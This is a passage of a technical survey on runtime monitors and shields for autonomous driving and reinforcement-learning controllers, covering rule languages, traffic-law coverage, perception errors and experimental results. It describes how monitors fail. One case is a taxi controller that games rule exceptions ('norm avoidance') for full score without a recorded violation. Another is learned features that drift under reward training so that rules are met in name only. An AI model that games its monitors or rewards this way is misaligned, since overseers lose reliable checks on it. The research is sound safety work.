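- Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe.

Suppose the controller wants to turn right at a red light and would pass 0.8 metres from a cyclist.

1. A labelling function turns the state into facts: the light is red, and the turn would bring the car within 1 metre of an object.
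2. A translator adds the norms, along with a constraint that the car can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives that the turn is unsafe, so the permission does not apply.
4. Turning right counts as proceeding and nothing overrides the ban, so SPINdle proves that the car must not turn right. The action is a violation.

If the turn is safe, the permission blocks the ban, the proof fails and the supervisor accepts the action. In symbols, an action $a$ in state $s$ violates the set of norms $\mathcal{N}$ if

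$$Th(s, \mathcal{N}) \;\vdash\; +\partial_O \lnot a$$

where $Th(s, \mathcal{N})$ is the collection of facts and rules, and $+\partial_O \lnot a$ means that an obligation not to do $a$ follows and no exception defeats it.

Norms that define terms ("counts as" norms) let engineers state a duty abstractly and define its terms separately. Neufeld tested this on a version of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. After eating a special pellet, the character can eat ghosts for extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person.

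The supervisor can work as a shield that removes forbidden actions during play, or it can hand out a penalty for each violation during training. Neufeld compared the two in 1,000 test games on a grid of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost:

| Training | Shield during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
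| Ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The shield stopped the ordinary player from eating ghosts but made it play very badly, because the shield kept interrupting the strategy it had learned. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects only at the gate that a road is private and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route. With penalties, the player learned to plan around the rule but still broke it in many games. Combining the shield with penalties worked best.

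In a larger maze with two ghosts, the shield did not reduce the number of wins, but the player still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. According to Neufeld, this probably happened when the player was trapped between two edible ghosts and had no permitted move left. A rule that checks one action at a time can't detect such a trap in advance.

Neufeld then added a norm that permitted eating blue ghosts. The shielded player went back to eating them, at 0.83 per game, and ate no orange ones. The player trained with penalties still avoided both colours, because its inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. It responded to the permission only after Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour. This supports the case for explicit rules, since the shielded player followed the new norm without any change to its inputs. It also shows that a network can learn a rule only if its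 inputs distinguish the cases that the rule treats differently.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on this work and criticises the shield because it can allow an action that is lawful now but makes a later violation unavoidable, as the example of the trapped player shows. In Alcaraz's system, several interested parties argue over whether a rule applies. The rule and its possible exceptions form a graph in which one statement can defeat another. For example, taxis are an exception to the ban on stopping in the road, but a nearby parking space defeats that exception, so the ban applies again.

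The system evaluates the state each action leads to, but only during training. The controller learns to predict its future reward and future violations. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In a simulated taxi task on a 10 by 10 grid with three rules, the controller learned to avoid all violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points.

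### Recognising the same vehicle

So far, each rule apart from Mirani's unfinished cases has needed only the current state and action. The Virginia code also forbids following another vehicle too closely, and following takes time. One could try to write this as "the car must not be too close to a vehicle at two consecutive steps":

$$G\,\lnot(too\_close \wedge X\, too\_close)$$

Suppose the car is too close to a van at step 1, changes lanes, and is too close to a different car at step 2. The feature is true at both steps, so the monitor raises an alarm, even though the car has not followed either vehicle for two steps. *Scene Flow Specifications* attributes the false alarm to the query, which loses the vehicle's identity when it reduces the scene graph to a yes or no. Writing a separate rule for each vehicle would not help, since nobody knows in advance which vehicles the car will meet.

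The researchers' solution is a language called SceneFlow, in which a symbol such as $e$ can stand for one particular object and keep standing for it at later steps:

$$too\_close\_to(e) \;\Leftrightarrow\; |relSet(Ego, \text{too close}) \cap \{e\}| > 0$$

$$\text{for every } e:\quad \lnot\big(too\_close\_to(e) \wedge X\,too\_close\_to(e)\big)$$

At every step, the monitor starts a new copy of the rule's automaton for each object that $e$ could stand for. In the lane-change example, it would create these copies:

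| Copy starts at | $e$ stands for | Too close at step 1 | Too close at step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | the van | yes | no | no violation |
| Step 1 | the other car | no | (copy has ended) | no violation |
| Step 2 | the van | | no | no violation |
| Step 2 | the other car | | yes | undecided until step 3 |

If the car is still too close to the same vehicle at step 3, the last copy reports a violation.

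An object has to stay in the graph after it disappears from view, because otherwise its symbol would no longer refer to anything, so engineers must decide which facts about the object to keep. They can keep the links between lanes, but not the colour of a traffic light the car can no longer see.

A monitor could instead keep a timer for each vehicle and treat "has been close behind this vehicle for 2.5 seconds" as a feature of the current state. The rule could then be written as a single-step rule, but the monitor would still have to store information from earlier steps and identify each vehicle from one step to the next.

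Rules on giving way need several symbols at once. The rule for two vehicles at a junction $j$ with a stop sign is:

$$\begin{aligned} &at(e_1,j) \wedge \lnot at(e_2,j) \wedge has\_stop\_sign(e_2) \;\wedge\; X\big(at(e_1,j) \wedge at(e_2,j)\big) \\ &\Rightarrow\; XX\Big(\big(at(e_2,j) \wedge \lnot fully\_in(e_2,j)\big)\; U\; \lnot at(e_1,j)\Big) \end{aligned}$$

If $e_1$ is already at the junction when $e_2$ arrives, $e_2$ must wait at the edge until $e_1$ has left. Neither $e_1$ nor $e_2$ has to be the car carrying the monitor, so the rule also detects other drivers who fail to wait.

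### How much of the Virginia code fits

To find out how often rules need this extra power, the *Scene Flow Specifications* researchers went through all 207 sections of the Virginia code's chapter on traffic. They set aside 93 that are administrative or make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the ban on driving for more than 13 hours in a day. The other 114 divide as follows:

| What the section needs | Sections |
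|---|---|
| The older SGSM language is enough | 87 |
| SGSM can express part of it, and the rest needs identity over time | 8 |
| All of it needs identity over time | 15 |
| Neither language can express it | 4 |

SGSM can therefore fully encode 76% of the applicable sections, a figure Toledo also gives. SceneFlow can encode 110 of them, or 96%. The 23 additional sections include some of the most important rules for safety. SGSM could not encode five of the 12 sections on right of way. This group includes the duty to give way to emergency vehicles, which a self-driving car operated by Cruise failed to do when it collided with a fire truck.

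The remaining four sections are catch-all provisions. One prohibits reckless driving, which it defines as driving that endangers anyone's "life, limb, or property". A more powerful logic would not help, because the section does not specify which manoeuvres count. Someone would have to replace it with more specific requirements for self-driving cars, or build a system that can apply a standard written in ordinary language. *Scene Flow Specifications* suggests both as future work.

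The 96% figure counts sections whose logical form fits the language, assuming that another program supplies the features. The section on following too closely is among the 110, but SceneFlow relies on the scene-graph generator to determine what counts as "too close". Other researchers have encoded the whole of Chinese traffic law by a similar standard. They include a variable in their formulas for whether another vehicle has priority and assume that an outside source provides its value.

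The researchers wrote out eight of the 23 new rules and checked them on the three driving systems from the SGSM study, again with ten routes each. The systems broke three of the rules:

| Rule | TCP | LAV | InterFuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to a vehicle that reached the junction first | 16 | 14 | 4 | 34 |
| Leave a junction in the lane that matches the one you entered from | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
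| Stay at least 7 m from a bicycle when passing it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **22** | **5** | **45** |

Virginia requires a gap of 3 feet from bicycles, which the researchers implemented as 2 metres between the centres of the two vehicles, and every system kept to that. The two bicycle violations occurred only after the researchers raised the distance to 7 metres to show that the monitor could detect a violation.

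The 34 failures to give way are more serious, although teams built these systems for a competition that did not score them on such rules. Some of the alarms may also depend on what counts as arriving at a junction. In a recorded scenario that the researchers expected to contain no violations, the monitor reported three failures to give way by other vehicles. In each case a vehicle had stopped several metres behind the line, so under the definition it had not arrived and had no place in the queue, though a human observer might well have given it one. The published results do not show how many of the 34 failures arose this way.

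### "Reasonable and prudent"

Critics of written rules can object that the law is deliberately vague. Under the Virginia code, a "reasonable and prudent" following distance depends on the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the road. A fixed distance ignores most of these factors.

A fixed limit on the gap between two cars can give wrong results because the safe gap depends on speed. Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$ and can brake equally hard, and the driver behind takes one second to react. The gap then has to be at least $v \times 1$ s, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 30 m at 30 m/s. A fixed limit of 20 m would raise a false alarm for a gap of 15 m at 10 m/s and miss a dangerous gap of 25 m at 30 m/s.

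The engineer can fix this by making the limit depend on speed. But suppose that the road is wet, and the car behind has worn tyres and can brake at only 5 m/s², while the one in front manages 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car behind then needs an additional

$$\frac{20^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{8}\right) = 15 \text{ m}$$

on top of the 20 m for the reaction time. The speed-based rule would accept a gap of 25 m, which is 10 m too short. A further refinement could include tyre grip, if the car has some way to measure it. Each refinement removes some errors and adds another feature that the monitor has to get right.

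No threshold will agree with a careful judge in every case, but many cases are clear. A following gap of 0.3 seconds at motorway speed is unreasonable in any traffic. An engineer can set one limit for cases like that and a higher one for cases that merely deserve attention. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap is below the lower limit and saves anything between the two for a person to review. This doesn't settle what is reasonable, but it reduces the number of unclear cases the monitor has to decide by itself.

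The choice of time limit can still determine whether a monitor detects any violations. *Scene Flow Specifications* tested two versions of the car-following rule, which allowed the car to stay too close for 0.5 or 2.5 seconds. In the recorded scenarios, the monitored car broke the 0.5-second limit three times and never broke the 2.5-second limit. The paper calls the 0.5-second limit unreasonably strict.

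Formal verification has this problem too, since a proof that the car never follows too closely needs a definition of "too closely". Legislators also face it, and for speed they often solve it by setting a numerical limit. Where the law gives no number, a court would still have to decide whether a car that violated the monitor's limit had also broken the law.

### Rules that conflict, and rules nobody wrote

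Even precise rules can contradict each other. In one recorded scenario in *Scene Flow Specifications*, a car reaches a junction first, then an ambulance arrives and runs the stop sign. The car correctly lets the ambulance through, but the monitor still reports the ambulance for failing to give way, because the section on stop signs, read alone, has no exception for emergency vehicles. *Scene Flow Specifications* cites "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance, as a possible remedy.

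Palumbo and colleagues let any rule that denies an action override every rule that allows it, which is simpler than ranking the rules. This suits a program that sends emails, because not sending one is usually harmless. It suits a car less well, because no action is always safe in traffic. With an ambulance behind it at a red light, the car would stay where it is, since the red-light rule denies crossing. Someone therefore has to rank the driving rules for each kind of conflict.

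Ranking norms can also hide violations. When two norms conflict, the normative supervisor treats an action that obeys the stronger one as fully compliant and does not record that it broke the weaker one. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but not for an agent that created the conflict itself.

In one version of Alcaraz's taxi task, a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and the speed limit did not apply to late taxis. There was no penalty for waiting to pick up a passenger, so the controller learned to delay the pick-up until evening and then drive fast. It earned the highest possible score without violating any rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A monitor for the same rules would not raise an alarm, because the rules allowed every action at the time the taxi took it. A rule that forbids this behavior would have to refer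 to how the taxi became late.

Rules about what to do after a violation cause another difficulty. A driver should not enter a junction on red, but one who does should clear it quickly. Neufeld shows that the supervisor cannot express this preference. Suppose the car must wait, but must cross promptly if it does not. Because the car can take only one action at a time, the duty to wait forbids every other action, and this ban defeats the duty to cross promptly. Crossing promptly and stopping in the middle of the junction then carry the same penalty.

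A monitor accepts any action its rules do not forbid. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the written policy permits. They also support the opposite default, which blocks every action that no rule allows. For a car, this would mean listing all the situations in which it may drive, and that list would have gaps too.

Abstract duties can make gaps easier to close. When Neufeld moved Pac-Man to the larger maze, which also had an orange ghost, one new line stating that eating an orange ghost counts as eating a person was enough to bring that ghost under the duty of benevolence. But the supervisor could not have inferred this from the word "benevolent", so without that line it would have recorded no violations even if the player had eaten every orange ghost.

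## Whether features can be read reliably from sensor data

Even a carefully written rule gives the wrong verdict if the monitor misreads the scene. In the SGSM and SceneFlow studies, the simulator supplied the true position of every vehicle. On a real road, the monitor has to estimate positions from cameras and other sensors, and Toledo warns that any error in the scene graph directly affects the verdict.

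### From a wrong feature to a wrong verdict

The effect of an error depends on how the rule uses the feature. With the van rule, failing to detect a vehicle can lead to a missed violation, and detecting one that isn't there can cause a false alarm.

The effect is reversed for rules that apply when something is absent. Another of Toledo and colleagues' six Virginia rules requires the car to accelerate when its lane is clear for 25 m and no stop sign or red or yellow light applies. If the perception system misses the van, the monitor wrongly treats this condition as met and flags the car for correctly braking.

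Most rules need several features, and the errors add up. The van rule needs three: the object is within 10 m, in the same lane, and in front. Suppose the monitor recognises each one correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. All three are then right in $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of steps. How often the precondition comes out wrong depends on the scene:

| Object | Features that are true | Chance of misjudging the precondition | Possible result |
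|---|---|---|---|
| Van ahead in the same lane | all three | $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$ | missed violation |
| Car ahead in the next lane | distance, in front | $0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 4.5\%$ | false alarm |
| Car behind in the next lane | distance | $0.05^2 \times 0.95 = 0.2\%$ | false alarm |

For any one object, a rule that joins features with "and" is therefore more likely to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. But the van rule applies if *any* object qualifies, so each additional vehicle adds a chance of a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm per step rises from 4.5% with one car ahead in the next lane to 13% with three.

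Real errors are rarely independent. All three features would be right in 95% of steps if they always failed together, and in 85% if they never did. Dependence between steps matters more. If errors were independent from step to step, the monitor would miss every step of a ten-step violation about three times in a billion. But a detector that overlooks a dark van in the shade will probably overlook it in the next image too, so the real chance of missing the whole violation could be much closer to 14%.

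Rules that extend over time can turn a momentary error into a lasting one. Suppose the car is on a road with no stop signs, so the automaton for the stop-sign rule is in state S2. If the perception system falsely reports a sign for a single step, the automaton moves to S3. At the next step the system no longer reports a sign and the car is still moving, so the automaton enters the violation state, S4, which it cannot leave. At two checks a second, a five-minute drive has 600 steps. If a phantom sign appears in 1% of them at random, the chance of completing the drive without a false alarm is $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%. An engineer could require the sign to appear in several consecutive steps before the feature becomes true, but the monitor would then respond later to real signs.

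### The same rules with true and estimated features

Running the same rules on true and estimated features measures the effect of grounding errors. Toledo and colleagues did this with M4PC (Monitoring for Property Compliance), a system that enforces the six rules, which they adapted from their earlier work on T4PC. M4PC estimates features in two stages. First, UniAD, a large neural network for driving, takes images from several cameras and outputs three-dimensional boxes around objects and the lane layout. Ordinary code then arranges these on a map seen from above, assigns vehicles and pedestrians to lanes, links signs and lights to the lanes they control, and measures distances.

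M4PC is a shield. At each step, it corrects the controller's command as follows:

1. It evaluates every precondition to find the rules that are active.
2. It intersects the allowed sets of the active rules.
3. If the command lies in the intersection, M4PC leaves it alone. Otherwise, it moves the command to the nearest allowed value.

In symbols, if rule $i$ has precondition $P_i$ and allowed set $Q_i$, the corrected action $a'$ is

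$$C = \bigcap_{i\,:\,P_i(s)\text{ is true}} Q_i, \qquad a' = \arg\min_{c \in C}\, |c - a|$$

When the van is 8 m ahead and the command is +0.3, only the van rule is active, and M4PC changes the command to −0.25. If a stop sign within 10 m also applies to the moving car, a second rule allows only −1.00. That is then the only command both rules allow, so the car brakes fully.

The method requires the intersection to contain at least one action, and Toledo and colleagues leave it to the developer to ensure this. Their own published rules seem to break this condition when the car is standing at a stop sign with another vehicle 8 m ahead in its lane. One rule requires braking because something is within 10 m, and another requires an acceleration of 0.75 because nothing is within 7 m.

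They tested M4PC in the CARLA simulator on TCP, InterFuser and Pylot, a system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. TCP received the two stop-sign rules, InterFuser the four rules about traffic lights and vehicles ahead, and Pylot five of the six. Each system drove ten routes five times without M4PC, five times with M4PC using true features, and five times with M4PC using estimated features. The table gives the average number of incidents per route, with the standard deviation between drives:

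| System | Incident | Without M4PC | True features | Estimated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Stop-sign infraction | 1.10 ± 1.23 | 0.12 ± 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.40 |
| TCP | Collision with a vehicle | 0.10 ± 0.36 | 0.04 ± 0.20 | 0.22 ± 0.55 |
| InterFuser | Red-light infraction | 0.42 ± 0.67 | 0.04 ± 0.20 | 0.42 ± 0.64 |
| InterFuser | Collision with a vehicle | 0.64 ± 0.88 | 0.34 ± 0.59 | 0.54 ± 0.79 |
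| InterFuser | Collision with a pedestrian | 0.26 ± 0.49 | 0.10 ± 0.36 | 0.12 ± 0.39 |
| Pylot | Stop-sign infraction | 0.44 ± 0.54 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.43 |
| Pylot | Red-light infraction | 0.54 ± 0.86 | 0.38 ± 0.64 | 0.52 ± 0.99 |

With estimated features, M4PC kept most of its benefit for TCP's stop signs and about half of it for Pylot's, but it prevented almost no red-light infractions. Toledo and colleagues think UniAD has trouble detecting traffic lights at a distance. The stop-sign rules apply only within 10 m of the sign, while the red-light rule has no distance limit. Under InterFuser's rules, missing a red light also means that the rule requiring braking doesn't apply and that, if the lane ahead is clear, another rule requires the car to accelerate.

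The most worrying result is that TCP's collisions rose from 5 to 11 in 50 drives with estimated features. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to their choice of rules, since neither of TCP's two rules is about avoiding vehicles. But with the same rules and true features, TCP's collisions fell to 2. A likelier cause is the rule that makes a car standing at a stop sign accelerate if nothing is within 7 m ahead. Toledo and colleagues report that UniAD is poor at detecting very close objects. If it misses the car in front, M4PC replaces a correct decision to wait with an acceleration of 0.75.

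The rise could also be due to chance. If the 50 drives are treated as independent, it is about 1.3 standard errors, whereas the fall in TCP's stop-sign infractions with estimated features is almost five. Both results are less certain than these figures suggest, because the drives repeat the same ten routes. Toledo and colleagues report significance only for the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, and only with true features. Pylot's score rose from 69.0 to 80.5 ($p = 0.0155$). TCP's rose from 76.9 to 87.2 ($p = 0.0504$), which they count as significant although it is just above the usual limit of 0.05. With estimated features, InterFuser's score hardly changed, at 60.1 compared with 59.4.

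Even with true features, InterFuser got stuck behind an obstacle on 26% of drives with M4PC, but never without it. Toledo and colleagues explain that InterFuser alone would creep forward, hit the obstacle and carry on, while M4PC kept it stationary. They consider stopping safer and leave it to the planner to find a way around.

### Asking a vision-language model

M4PC can only use objects that UniAD detects and relations that someone has programmed. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can in principle answer questions about any feature an engineer can describe. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues (2025) investigated using such models to generate scene graphs from real photographs.

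They needed photographs with known relations, so they built a data set called DriST from three collections of driving images: nuScenes, Waymo and KITTI. These already contained hand-checked boxes around objects but no relations. For each image, a program converts the boxes to a common coordinate system centred on the car. It traces a line from the car to each object and removes any object that another one hides. It then writes the remaining relations as triplets, such as "vehicle, within 25 m, ego", where "ego" is the car with the camera. DriST covers vehicles, people and bicycles, with six relations:

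- left of, in front of or right of the car, which correspond to equal thirds of the camera's view
- within 25 m, 25 to 40 m away, or 40 to 60 m away, based on braking distances at 25, 35 and 45 mph

Toledo describes four ways to prompt the model, from a general request about the whole scene to a specific question about an object in a marked box.

This vocabulary is too coarse for the van rule because it has no 10 m limit and no lanes. On a bend, a van in the car's own lane can appear in the left third of the view, while a parked car beside the road appears in the middle. Toledo and colleagues list the missing lanes as a reason for building a different scene-graph generator for M4PC. A more detailed set of questions could cover lanes, but the model would have to answer correctly, and two studies with robots found that small models often don't.

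### Features from reference pictures

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* dispenses with both definitions and questions. The engineer supplies one or more pictures in which the feature is true. A pretrained network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The feature is true at step $t$ if the current embedding $z_t$ is close enough to one of the reference embeddings:

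$$\min_{g \,\in\, \text{references}} \lVert z_t - g \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

In one example, the reference pictures show a robot gripper that isn't holding an object. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.409. The feature "not holding the object" is true for the first three steps, where the distance is below $\varepsilon$, and becomes false at the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object.

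The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines the balance between missed cases and false ones. The researchers choose it from recorded runs in which they know when the feature was true. One method maximises the F1 score, which is high only if both precision (the share of "true" readings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found) are high. The other method, conformal calibration, is meant for safety. For each of $n$ recorded runs, it notes the largest distance at which the feature was still true. It then sets $\varepsilon$ to the $k$-th smallest of these distances, where

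$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and an accepted error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 18. For a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 90% chance that the monitor recognises the feature whenever it is true. In a simulated navigation task, this method raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The guarantee does not hold if new runs differ from the recorded ones, for instance because the robot has moved to a room with different lighting.

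This monitor had a mean F1 score of 0.81 on recordings of real robot arms, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model given a description of the task in words. The test covered only five recordings, and Qwen2-VL had 2 billion parameters, so a larger model might do much better. The monitor put the phases of the task in the right order in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different phases looked too similar for the embeddings to separate them. In a simulated task, sorting blocks into boxes of matching colours, the monitor's F1 score was only 0.59.

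An engineer who supplies reference pictures of a van 10 m ahead can't easily tell whether the feature depends on the distance, the size of the van or the colour of the road. The researchers acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these features. A rule such as "never drop the object before reaching the box" can still be readable, but a safety officer can't check what "drop" means by reading the rule.

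### Features learned from verdicts

NEUPRO, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the written rules and learns the features in them. Labelling every feature in every training image would take a lot of work, so people mostly label only whether the scene satisfies each rule.

NEUPRO uses a detector called Grounding DINO to find the objects in the image. A small trainable network then gives each feature a truth value between 0 and 1. To evaluate a rule, NEUPRO replaces "and" with multiplication, "not $x$" with $1 - x$, and "or" with a smooth version of the maximum. Suppose a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. If these two features have truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, the scene is unsafe to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a person has labelled the scene safe, training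 lowers one or both values.

A single label for the overall verdict doesn't identify which feature was wrong. Unless the training images include scissors far from people and people near empty grippers, the network may learn two features that together give the right verdict but don't mean what their names suggest. Ye and colleagues therefore tested eight features individually. NEUPRO did better than two vision-language models, but each feature had only five test images, so this is weak evidence that the features have the right meanings.

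The evidence on verdicts is stronger. Across seven tasks with real robots, NEUPRO judged 92% of scenes correctly, compared with 55% for Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. Adding the rules to Qwen3.5's prompt did not improve its overall accuracy. In another test, the systems judged whether an object held above a laptop was dangerous, with hard objects such as a cup counted as dangerous and soft ones such as a towel as safe. NEUPRO was right about every object, while Qwen3.5 was right about 96% of the soft objects and none of the hard ones, so it must have answered "safe" nearly every time.

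NEUPRO works from a single still image, so it can't recognise that a cup is slipping. It also has no information about objects that Grounding DINO misses, and training on verdicts can't correct that.

### One word, several definitions

A feature that works in one setting may need a different definition in another. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, show this with "left of" in three video games:

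| Game | When the player is "left of" something |
|---|---|
| Kangaroo | The player is to the left of a ladder and on the same platform |
| Seaquest | The player is to the left of a diver, at any depth |
| Skiing | The player is to the left of the midpoint between two flags further down the slope |

Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, wrote the definitions of features such as "left of ladder" as short programs. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, a player that used these programs unchanged scored 1,112 points with GPT-4o's definitions and 910 with Claude's, compared with 3,683 with an expert's. GPT-4o's "left of ladder" was true across almost the whole width of the screen but within too narrow a range of heights, while Claude's had nearly the opposite fault.

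GRAIL starts from the language model's definition and lets the player adjust it during training to earn more points. This raised the scores to 3,540 and 3,625, close to the expert's. But some adjusted features were wrong. In some runs, "left of ladder" became true for a ladder on another platform. "On ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned the largest reward.

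A monitor shouldn't use features whose meaning can change when the controller is trained for reward. If training can change what "too close" means, the controller may come to satisfy the rule without driving any differently. Engineers can avoid this by fitting the features to separate labels and then freezing them. They still have to check the definitions wherever the car is going to drive. For example, "in my lane" is simple to define on a motorway, but people may disagree about what it means at a junction without markings.

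### When monitor and controller misread the same image

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a monitor will be, because the monitor matters most when the controller is making a mistake. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{controller fails}) \times P(\text{monitor fails} \mid \text{controller fails})$$

Suppose the controller fails in 1% of steps and the monitor misreads 5% of images. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05% of steps. If the monitor instead misreads 60% of the images on which the controller fails, both fail in 0.6% of steps, twelve times as often, though the monitor's average accuracy may be the same.

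The risk is greatest when the monitor takes its features from inside the network it is checking. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, developed a way to do this for an image classifier. The classifier's encoder turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, $z$, and its last layer turns the list into a class such as "truck". Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear formula, $Mz + d$, that translates this list into the representation used by CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP represents text in the same way, so one can compare the translated image with a concept. A concept such as "wheels" is the average $q$ of several captions that mention it:

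$$wheels > ears \;\Leftrightarrow\; \cos(Mz + d,\; q_{wheels}) > \cos(Mz + d,\; q_{ears})$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The test shows only that the image is more like "wheels" than like "ears", so it cannot directly express a condition such as "within 10 m". The translation accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations of new images. Mangal and colleagues checked 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks. Most held in a large share of the images, except those about text on the truck.

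The method needs little extra computation because the classifier has already done most of the processing, but the monitor inherits the classifier's errors. In one case, the classifier misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly from the image itself, but labelled it "ship" when given the translated list.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) counted such cases in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. The same classifier got 163 of about 5,000 test images wrong. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly from the images themselves, but got 61 of the 145 (42%) wrong when given the translated lists. In the other 84 cases, the list was good enough and the mistake was in the classifier's last layer, where a monitor that reads the list might detect it. When an attacker had altered the images in ways too small for people to see, about 93%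 of the errors were already in the list.

A separate network does better, but its errors aren't independent of the classifier's either. CLIP is wrong on only 1.2% of the test images, so with independent errors it would have been wrong on about 2 of the 163 images the classifier got wrong. It was wrong on 18 of them, or 11%. Images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for another, even when the two differ in design and training data.

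Hu and colleagues also used the concepts as a run-time monitor, which checks the results of all 324 comparisons for a new image against typical results for right and wrong answers. They report a detection accuracy of about 80% in their introduction, but in their results table the monitor detects only 16.3% of ordinary misclassifications overall and accepts 95.1% of correct answers. The table also lists detection rates of 50% or more for every class, which can't average to 16.3%. Only about 40 misclassified images were left for this test, so none of these figures is reliable. The monitor did better with deliberately altered images, detecting 68% of those from one strong attack and accepting 79% of unaltered ones. A corrupted representation can therefore look unusual as a whole even when single features in it are wrong.

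M4PC avoids sharing a representation with the controller because UniAD is separate from all three driving systems. Its success with TCP's stop signs shows that a separate network can recognise a situation that the controller handles badly. InterFuser's red lights are a harder case because the controller has an extra close-up of the centre of the image for distant lights, and may well detect them better than the monitor does. Toledo and colleagues did not report how often UniAD and the driving system misread the same scene, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

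More varied sources of information can help. Toledo considers detailed road maps promising. A map that lists stop signs and lanes works in fog and sunshine alike, although roadworks can make it wrong. A vision-language model could also report that its image is unreliable if the monitor prompts it to. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, 2025) found that these models can detect image corruption but report it only when asked directly.

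### Rules with probabilities

Perception networks usually produce a degree of confidence, which a monitor discards if it rounds every feature to true or false. Suppose the network is 95% sure that an object is within 10 m, 98% sure that it is in front, and 45% sure that it is in the car's lane. After rounding, the lane feature is false and the monitor raises no alarm. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 42% chance that the rule applies. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%.

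*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) builds a shield on this idea. Its rules are written in ProbLog, a logic language in which each fact can have a probability. In the paper's driving example, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards a real obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$.

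The shield doesn't forbid accelerating, but makes it less likely. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the controller chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the corrected probability is

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the average safety of the controller's choices. For a controller that accelerates or brakes with equal probability, and for which braking is always safe, this average is $0.5 \times 0.28 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.64$. The probability of accelerating falls from 50% to $0.14 / 0.64 \approx 22\%$. That is an improvement over the original controller, but the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle about once in five times. A monitor with a strict alarm threshold would object every time.

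In three simple games, with perception networks more than 99% accurate, controllers trained with this shield committed 24.5% fewer violations during training than those trained with a shield that rounds each reading. The advantage was just as large with perfect sensors, at 25.7%, where there was nothing to round. Most of it probably comes from another difference between the two methods, which is that the probabilistic shield lets the controller learn from the estimated safety of every available action, including those it doesn't take. Yang and colleagues instead conclude from the first result that rounding is harmful even with good sensors.

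Probabilistic rules also need calibrated probabilities. When a network assigns a probability of 95%, it should be right in 95% of such cases, at dusk as well as at noon. ProbLog treats the basic facts as independent unless the engineer writes a rule that connects them, so a dirty lens that spoils all three features would make the calculated chance of a violation wrong. If the detector misses the van, the monitor has no object to attach a probability to.

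## What checking costs at each step

At each step, a monitor has to check the van rule for only one state and one action. Proving the rule before deployment requires covering every input to which it applies, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The monitor runs after the network has chosen its action, so checking a controller with a hundred million parameters takes no more computation than checking one with a few hundred. The amount of computation depends on the number of objects in the scene, the form of the rules, and the work of extracting features from sensor data.

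### A loop for each variable

To evaluate "some" or "every", a program goes through the objects one by one. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2013) write out a condition with four variables as nested loops and arrive at a running time proportional to $n^4$ for $n$ objects. In general, a condition with $k$ variables needs at most about $n^k$ tests:

| Variables | 10 objects | 40 objects | 100 objects |
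|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the van rule) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 3 (giving way: two vehicles and a junction) | 1,000 | 64,000 | 1,000,000 |
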